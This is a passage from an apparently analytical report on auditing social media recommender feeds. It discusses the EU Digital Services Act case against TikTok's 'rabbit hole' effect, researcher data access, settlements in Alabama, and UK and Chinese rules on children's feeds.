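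Auditors have reasons not to set their own limits. The DSA does not limit any category's share of a feed, and the audit rules direct auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation. If each firm set its own limit for sad videos, a platform's result would depend on which firm it had hired. BDO warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results, as the choice of unit did for the two hypothetical users described earlier.

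Holznagel accepts that the law is uncertain but thinks auditors should interpret it anyway, much as lower courts do before a higher court settles a question. His argument is persuasive for words such as "timely", where an auditor can justify a specific number of days. It is harder to apply to lawful videos, because a private company paid by the platform would be deciding how much sad content is too much.

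An auditor could measure the feed without making that decision. The report could give the share, its margin of error and the longest runs for each age group, and explain that no legal standard exists for judging them. The audit rules already require auditors to explain why they can't reach a conclusion, and don't prevent them from publishing their measurements. The same approach would work during an investigation. The auditor would have good reason to withhold a verdict, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, but that wouldn't justify failing to collect data.

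Cost is a more practical objection, since these firms audit dozens of obligations a year. Labelling is the main expense, because a platform can extract impressions from its own logs. The earlier calculation gave about 310 users with 100 videos each, or about 31,000 videos. A model could label most of them if people checked a sample.

### Proposals for measuring risk

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a policy brief published before the detailed audit rules, starts from the problem that "mental well-being" is too vague to test. It proposes that an audit team first study the platform and choose people to consult, including those affected. The team would then write scenarios, choose and carry out measurements for the most important ones, and publish a report that others could reproduce.

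Each scenario specifies who is affected, what the harm is, which part of the platform is involved and what might follow. In one example, a social media feed shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm, which worsens the crisis. An auditor could turn this into a quantity from the earlier chapters, such as the proportion of users aged 18 to 24 whose feeds were more than 5% self-harm videos in any week. Clinicians could help set the 5% threshold, and everybody could see what the auditor had tested.

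A scenario audit finds only the problems its designers thought to test for. If the platform helps choose the scenarios, it may favour those it expects to pass. Meßmer and Degeling propose involving outside experts and affected groups from the beginning. A random sample of ordinary feeds would also be useful, because it could reveal problems that no scenario covered.

Sekwenz and colleagues focus on sampling and propose a separate sample and codebook for each risk, in the languages of the member states and at relevant times, such as before an election. Two people would label every item, and a team of experts would settle their disagreements. This would be a large improvement on the first risk assessments. TikTok, for example, looked for election problems such as misinformation by sampling top-rated videos and content around high-priority events, so it couldn't show how common these problems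 were in ordinary feeds.

They also distinguish samples taken before moderation, which show what people try to post, from samples taken afterwards, which show what remains. Neither shows what people see unless the auditor weights the posts by views or samples impressions directly. They designed their method largely for checking moderation, so an auditor of recommenders would have to adapt it by sampling users first and then impressions from each user's feed.

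Solarova and colleagues suggest adding test accounts like those in the advertising study that some of the same researchers ran. An auditor has an advantage over academics because the platform must cooperate and could exempt the accounts from its bot detection. The platform's engineers would then know which accounts belonged to the auditor, so the auditor should keep some accounts hidden from the platform.

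### Researchers' access to platform data

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, qualified researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on it, such as posts and view counts, to study systemic risks. They don't need to work for an auditor or belong to a university.

Article 40(4) requires researchers to be vetted before they can get data that isn't public. They apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For TikTok, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They can ask only for the data their research needs. The platform then has 15 days to request a change if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security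 or trade secrets. If it requests a change, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

This second route had little practical use until the Commission adopted a delegated act with the detailed procedure in July 2025. The act took effect on 29 October 2025, which probably explains why BDO found no requests under Article 40(4) at X in the period to June 2025. Its preamble gives examples of what researchers may request, including individual users' exposure to content, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Those are the records needed to measure a content mix and to separate the recommender's effect from users' choices.

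The public-data route has a longer but discouraging record. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made access to public data too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. Delays continued into 2026. The SIMODS team's appeal to X, for example, went unanswered. Auditors have provided little check on these problems, since KPMG gave no conclusion on Article 40(12) for TikTok and BDO gave none for X.

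A vetted team could measure rabbit holes with a small data request. It would need a random sample of users in each age group, identified by code instead of name. For each impression, it would need the video's identifier, the time, the seconds watched and whether the video came from the For You feed. TikTok would have to preserve copies of deleted videos or provide its own labels for them. The team wouldn't need the scoring formula, so TikTok would have a weaker trade-secret objection than it would to a request for the weights.

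Privacy is a stronger objection, because a list of watched videos can reveal who someone is even without a name. TikTok could offer to let the researchers work on the records inside its own secure system. That would protect users, and the research would still be possible if the team could run its own labelling model and export the totals.

The researchers would still depend on TikTok to draw the sample and log the impressions correctly, so they should ask for the sampling code and check some records against donated histories. A good published estimate could also give TikTok's next auditor a figure to test, because the European Commission's rules let auditors use research by vetted researchers when they examine a platform's risk assessment and safeguards.

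## How regulators have investigated feeds themselves

Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand a platform's internal documents and data and run its own tests, so it doesn't depend on hired auditors or vetted researchers to find out what the platform recommends. It did both in its case against TikTok. On 6 November 2026, it announced preliminary findings that the rabbit hole effect of the For You feed breaks the law. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission makes a decision. According to Martin, officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform, and they knew of no similar enforcement elsewhere.

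### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its proceedings on 19 February 2024. Before the November findings, it had issued four other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, on researchers' access to data, advertising transparency, the protection of minors and addictive design. The addictive design findings overlap most with the new case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender together, while the November findings concern only which videos the recommender picks.

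Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release in which the Commission explains that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the recommender treats this as a sign of interest and supplies more of them. Stroebele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson listed the possible effects as stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, body dissatisfaction, and worsening eating disorders or other mental health problems.

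The Commission accuses TikTok of breaking Article 34 of the DSA by not adequately assessing how its recommender can lead people into rabbit holes. Officials accept that TikTok identified some of these problems in its risk assessments, so the complaint is that it didn't then analyse them properly. Isola notes that TikTok's report gives little information about what users receive after they first watch a video on a sensitive theme, including how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether such sequences keep people in the app for longer. The Commission also accuses TikTok of breaking Article 35, saying its safeguards weren't reasonable, proportionate and effective.

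Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and experts helped them analyse roughly 20,000 videos. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, because the accusation concerns how the feed responds to a user, which an outsider can observe without seeing the code.

Regulators deliberately focused on lawful videos that TikTok's rules allow, which one official called the "least harmful", so TikTok cannot answer that it removes more rule-breaking videos every year. But this focus makes harm harder to prove, because the case against a "what I eat in a day" video depends entirely on how many of them someone watches and how that affects them.

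An official described the harmful pattern as a chain of "hundreds or even thousands" of videos of the same kind. The official presumably meant hundreds of similar videos with others mixed in, because an unbroken run that long is implausible. Even if two thirds of a feed were on one subject, as in Baumann and colleagues' gaming feeds, the chance that any particular 100 videos in a row would all match is less than one in a hundred million billion. If the official did mean a mixed sequence, the Commission should define the pattern by the number of similar videos in a given window. Otherwise, TikTok will easily show that unbroken chains of that length don't occur.

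### Three safeguards the Commission calls ineffective

TikTok says it breaks up repetition and gives people control over their feeds. The Commission examined both claims and preliminarily rejected them. Each conclusion calls for a different comparison:

| Safeguard | The Commission's view | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Doesn't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear | Densest 50-video windows for users with and without dispersion |
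| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly | The theme's share in equal windows before and after a refresh, continued until it stops changing |
| "Not interested" | Stops working after a while, because viewing time counts for more | Accounts with the same history, some marking the theme and others not |

Kaplan and colleagues' tests with cloned accounts support part of the last finding. Some feeds filled up again with a topic after the accounts had marked it and then gone back to watching it. But the button usually reduced a topic more than skipping did, so "ineffective" would be too strong a description of the button in general, although the Commission's own tests may have used different subjects or followed accounts for longer.

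The finding on dispersion depends on what "sufficiently" means. If dispersion cuts the proportion of teenagers with very concentrated feeds from 1% to 0.8%, it works but leaves most of the problem in place. The Commission has to decide what reduction would have been enough, or show that TikTok could have achieved a much larger reduction at a reasonable cost.

Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its architecture and its commitment to safety. The company also said it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". Its statement included no figures, although the experiment in which TikTok withheld dispersion from some American users may have produced evidence to support its position.

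TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The proceedings have no fixed deadline. According to Stroebele Romero, the Commission described TikTok as cooperative so far and said it wants to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The part of the proceedings on advertising transparency ended in December 2025, when TikTok accepted binding commitments.

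The maximum fine, 6% of revenue, is still large. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. A 6% fine on that amount would be about $11 billion, compared with the €120 million that X was fined.

### Whether the case needed a figure for all users

The Commission has not announced what share of European users are in rabbit holes. Its two accusations require different evidence, and neither depends on knowing that share precisely, though critics could see the omission as a weakness in the case.

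The Commission can use TikTok's risk assessment and the internal documents behind it to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly. It needs to establish that the risk was serious enough to deserve analysis and that the analysis was missing or poor. Article 34 requires platforms to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. For a rabbit hole, probability means roughly how many users get such a feed and how often, so a platform with complete logs ought to have estimated it. If TikTok never did, the missing estimate supports the Commission's case.

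To show that the safeguards fail, the Commission needs evidence of how the feed responds when someone uses them. It can give accounts a certain history, use a safeguard, and record whether similar videos keep coming. A few dozen well-designed accounts could establish that the feed behaves this way for users like them, but not how many such users exist, even with 20,000 videos. If 40 accounts supplied 500 videos each, and videos within one feed had a correlation of 0.1, the whole collection would carry as much information as about 390 independent videos. With 200 accounts supplying 100 each, the equivalent would be about 1,835. Neither collection would describe ordinary users unless investigators had drawn the feeds from a random sample of them.

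TikTok could object that a mechanism isn't a systemic risk, because few people may watch nothing but dieting videos, as the test accounts do. That is a fair objection, and the best way to answer it is with TikTok's own data. The Commission could ask TikTok how many users get heavily concentrated feeds. Even 1% of its 45 million or more monthly users in the EU would be at least 450,000 people. Officials said they obtained internal data, so they may already have a similar figure.

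The figure matters more for the fine and remedy that follow a breach. When the Commission sets a fine, the DSA requires it to consider the infringement's nature, gravity, duration and recurrence, and gravity depends partly on how many people were affected. Requiring TikTok to rebuild its feed for every European adult is also easier to justify if the harm affects hundreds of thousands of people rather than a few hundred.

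Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) argues that the Commission needn't wait for a final decision, because the DSA allows interim measures when users face a risk of serious damage. This complaint is reasonable after more than two and a half years of proceedings. But interim measures require evidence of urgency, and recent data on how many minors a mechanism affects supports urgency better than the fact that it has operated for years.

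### Changing the feed and checking the change

At this stage, the Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and regularly test its algorithm. A spokesperson said TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe.

Dropping viewing time from the score would change which videos come first. In the invented scoring example from the beginning, the tearful monologue outscored the joke, 2.02 to 0.6, almost entirely because the user would watch the monologue for longer. Without viewing time, the joke would score 0.1 and the monologue 0.02. The change would help most where people watch something because it upsets them.

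Removing viewing time as a signal wouldn't end rabbit holes, because likes can feed the same loop. Someone who likes every sad song would still get more sad songs. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people also like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later. Explicit signals are also scarce. Even the data donors with the most personalised feeds liked only 14% of their videos, while every impression produces a viewing time. A recommender without viewing time might rely more on overall popularity, and nobody can predict how that would change the share of sad videos in a teenager's feed. TikTok could find out with a randomised test lasting several weeks.

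An auditor could check from outside whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time. The auditor would copy one viewing history into 40 new accounts, then have 20 watch every dieting video to the end and 20 skip those videos, with the accounts otherwise behaving identically. If viewing time no longer counts, the two groups should receive about the same share of dieting videos. If that share varies among accounts within each group with a standard deviation of six percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5.3 points. Kaplan and colleagues' cooking trial found a much larger difference of 14.5 points between watching and skipping.

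TikTok and the Commission would first have to agree on what viewing time means. A recommender could ignore the number of seconds watched and still use whether a user finished, replayed or swiped away a video, which gives nearly the same information. An order that mentioned only viewing time might therefore change little. The regulator would also have to state how small a difference between the groups counts as no difference, because finding none with a few accounts is weak evidence of compliance.

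The demand for regular testing is even less specific. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the press release doesn't describe the tests, and suggests an independent audit with published results. TikTok already tests its recommender constantly. The document about its dispersion experiment reportedly discussed the effect on daily active users, so a company could meet a duty to test without measuring repetition. A useful commitment would specify the outcome to measure, such as the most videos on each theme in any 50-video window, along with the age groups, the sample and the publication date.

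The Commission wants to extend part of its TikTok case to other platforms through the KIDS Act, which it proposed in September 2026. The proposal is now under negotiation. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

A rule against relying "solely" on engagement gives auditors little to test. TikTok already uses language, country and the topics people pick at sign-up, so on a literal reading it complies. A platform could also comply by giving a child's stated wishes 1% of the weight and engagement 99%. A stronger rule would specify which signal takes priority when they conflict. Auditors could then test it with accounts that reject a theme through the controls but keep watching it when it appears, and check whether it appears less often.

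The Commission was also due to present its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Isola expects it to require effective controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Such controls would affect how long people watch more directly than what they see.

### Secret tests, and platforms that recognise an auditor

Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building the investigative tools whose methods they keep secret. The worry is that a platform might recognise the test accounts and give them a better feed than everyone else. If it recognises a fraction $d$ of them and shows them a share $s_c$ instead of the usual share $s$, the audit measures

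$$s_{\text{audit}} = (1-d)\,s + d\,s_c$$

If 30% of the videos in ordinary feeds are sad, but the platform recognises 60% of the auditor's accounts and shows them 5% sad videos, the auditor will report 15%. Collecting more videos from the same accounts wouldn't reveal the error.

Companies have changed what regulators see on their services. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them a version of the app with cars that didn't exist. Uber recognized them partly by where they opened the app and which payment cards they used. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta staff had found out which search terms people in Japan used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams, but a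 regulator who kept using those terms would have seen a much larger improvement than Facebook users did.

A platform can also change its behaviour during a study without trying to deceive anyone. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily altered its feed around the 2020 American election in ways that reduced misinformation. Academics were working with Meta at the time to compare its usual feed with a chronological one, so for part of the experiment they were not measuring the usual feed. An audit run just before an election could easily find less misinformation than the platform normally shows.

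Theoretical work suggests that outsiders will struggle to catch deliberate deception. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a remote service can give a user a false explanation for a decision, and that the user can't detect the lie from that one answer. The user has to find contradictions between answers. Investigators of a feed can similarly compare sources that the platform would have to falsify separately, such as test accounts, donated viewing histories and the company's internal data. The Commission has access to TikTok's internal data, which protects against gaming better than secrecy alone. If dispersion looked effective for test accounts but not in the records of similar real users, investigators would have reason to suspect that TikTok had recognised the test accounts.

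There is no public evidence that TikTok gave investigators a cleaned-up feed. Doing so would normally make a platform look better, so it can't easily explain an unfavourable result. If TikTok had recognised some of the Commission's accounts, its actual recommendations would probably be worse than those the Commission found. The risk of a cleaned-up feed is greater when the Commission checks a fix that TikTok has announced, because a favourable result would then end the matter.

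Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the Commission's work. They can't tell whether the 20,000 videos came from test accounts, real users' records or both, what share of them experts considered harmful in large quantities, or how often two experts agreed. TikTok will see much of the file, although the right of access doesn't extend to the Commission's internal documents. The accused company will therefore see more of the evidence than independent scientists do, even though it is the one with a motive to game the tests.

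The Commission could publish most of what a scientist would need without helping anyone recognise a test account. It could release the theme definitions, the labels, the rates of agreement between experts, the number of accounts by age and country, and the results with their margins of error. It could withhold the accounts' identities, the network addresses and devices, the timing of sessions and the exact viewing scripts. It could publish old scripts once it had replaced them. It could also give a few vetted researchers the full method under a duty of confidentiality and ask them to repeat the tests on their own accounts. If the case reaches the EU's courts, matching results would help answer TikTok's claim that the findings are inaccurate.

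### Alabama's settlement

American states have mostly pursued TikTok through consumer protection and child safety claims. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2025) alleged dangerous and deceptive marketing of the app. When it announced the lawsuit, the office (2025) accused TikTok of feeding young people damaging content while lying to parents about safety. According to *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026* (Everett, 2026), the state also thought TikTok had misrepresented tools such as "Restricted Mode".

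For a deception claim, unlike the EU's case, the state would have to compare what TikTok told parents with what children saw. If TikTok had said that Restricted Mode keeps out mature videos, finding such videos on a few accounts with the setting on might be enough to contradict it, whatever share of all teenagers used the setting. But the state never had to present such evidence to a jury, because TikTok settled on 25 September 2026, three days before the trial was due to open. TikTok has now settled every case against it that courts had picked for trial, so none of those cases has tested the evidence about its feed.

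CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reports that TikTok will pay Alabama at least $100 million, and up to $300 million under certain conditions. Teenagers in the state will get a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. These terms limit the time teenagers spend in the app but could leave the mix of videos unchanged.

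One term of TikTok's settlement with Alabama concerns the mix of videos in the feed. CBS News reports that teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised, while Everett reports that their accounts will have such a feed by default. Both may be describing the same clause. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, describes the terms as roughly similar to those of Meta's settlement with nearly every state that summer. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that Meta must let teenagers select a non-personalised feed as their default, which shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order.

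How much the clause achieves probably depends on whether the feed is optional or the default. Few of TikTok's EU users have set up its keyword filters, and few teenagers may choose an unfamiliar feed. An auditor could measure how many do with one number from TikTok.

If TikTok's version works as Meta's does, it would be much easier to audit than a personalised feed. Two test accounts that follow the same creators should get the same videos in the same order, whatever they watched before. A single unexplained difference would be enough to start an inquiry, with no need for a margin of error. Watching a video would also no longer affect later recommendations, although someone who follows 50 creators of sad videos would still have a sad feed, by explicit choice.

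Commission officials told reporters that Alabama's deal "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their case does. That is true of the personalised feed, which most teenagers may keep, but the Commission doesn't yet have a binding agreement, as Alabama does. The Meta settlement also shows that American regulators are willing to write measurable limits into a deal. Lowenstein Sandler reports that it requires false positive rates for checking minors' ages to be at most 10% for those aged 16 and 17 and 3% for those aged 13 to 15 within a year. The states could have limited repetition in the same way.

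### Who controls the recommender in the United States

The federal government has concentrated on who controls TikTok. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, partly out of concern that the Chinese government could use it to push its preferred narratives. The resulting deal closed in January 2026. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026), the new venture protects US users' data, moderates content and secures a recommender that it leases from ByteDance. TikTok said in January that the venture would retrain the recommender on US users' data in Oracle's cloud.

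These arrangements can reduce the opportunity for interference, but they don't reveal whether it happened. A security review can establish who has permission to change the code and whether anyone used that permission. It can't show whether videos about Tibet reach as many people as their viewers' reactions would predict, since a recommender's training data can lead it to suppress a subject even if nobody changes the code afterwards. To test the concern that led to the law, the government would need measurements of the feed from before and after the retraining. American researchers looked for a sudden change after the takeover, but they had only public view counts and could rule out only a large change.

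The new ownership also affects whether findings about the US app apply in other countries. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher at Curtin University in Australia, told Stokel-Walker in February that the US app was becoming "almost a complete fork". Isola was less sure that the versions would diverge, because American states were also suing over addictive design. If Leaver is right, the election study in *Nature* and the gaming and food experiment describe a recommender that Europeans no longer share, and a European regulator would have to repeat them locally before relying on them.

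### The UK's rules for children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 starts from types of content, and requires services that children are likely to use to prevent them from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published codes explaining how to comply, and the children's codes took effect in July 2025. Under these codes, services whose recommenders pose a significant risk should keep this material out of children's feeds and make other harmful material, such as violent or bullying content, less prominent.

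This approach suits video-by-video labelling. Since the expected share of the worst material in a child's feed is close to zero, an auditor doesn't need to argue about baselines or users' choices. By the rule of three, finding no such videos among 3,000 independent ones would suggest a share below 0.1%, provided the labeller rarely misses one. The approach is less suited to the material in the Commission's case, because a "what I eat in a day" video is unlikely to fall into any prohibited category. Ofcom's guidance partly fills this gap by treating content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair, or that shames people's bodies, as harmful to children. It would still not cover ordinary breakup songs, however many a child received.

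Under section 100 of the Act, Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test or demonstration, and can view the results remotely in real time, including how the algorithms operate. For example, an official could ask TikTok to run a new account registered to a 13-year-old and watch what the recommender does. Ofcom can also require a report from an outside expert at the company's expense, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A demonstration arranged with the company is the easiest test to manipulate because the engineers know which account the official is watching, so Ofcom would also need records from accounts that the company didn't choose.

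When a child has died, Section 101 lets Ofcom, at a coroner's request, require a platform to disclose what the child saw, how the child came to see it, including the role of algorithms, and how the child interacted with it. TikTok's reported review of the 16-year-old American's feed remains under court seal, whereas the British power would give equivalent records to a public official. A coroner would still need to compare the feed with those of other children to judge whether it was unusual.

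### China's campaign against "information cocoons"

The usual Chinese term for a feed that has narrowed to a few interests is "information cocoon". To reduce repetition, China's national provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, encourage platforms to remove duplicate content and break up runs of similar items, a practice TikTok calls dispersion. The provisions require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the interest labels attached to them. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment.

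In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies began a campaign that ran until February 2025. The agencies told platforms to build safeguards against information cocoons, make recommendations more varied, stop inducing addiction with highly similar content, and provide proper "not interested" functions. Companies inspected themselves, and then local officials checked the results.

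The instructions go further than anything the Commission has ordered so far, and they came without a long legal dispute over evidence. They also leave the measurement to the companies and officials. The 2022 provisions set no numerical limit on repetition and don't require platforms to publish how repetitive their feeds are, so researchers can't use them to tell whether Douyin's feed became more varied after the campaign.

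The rules also require platforms to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content the authorities approve of. This requirement would distort any measure of variety. If a platform replaced some of a user's repeated heartbreak videos with state news and patriotic history, the feed's entropy would rise and the campaign's aim would be met, even if the user had lost the few videos that criticised the government.
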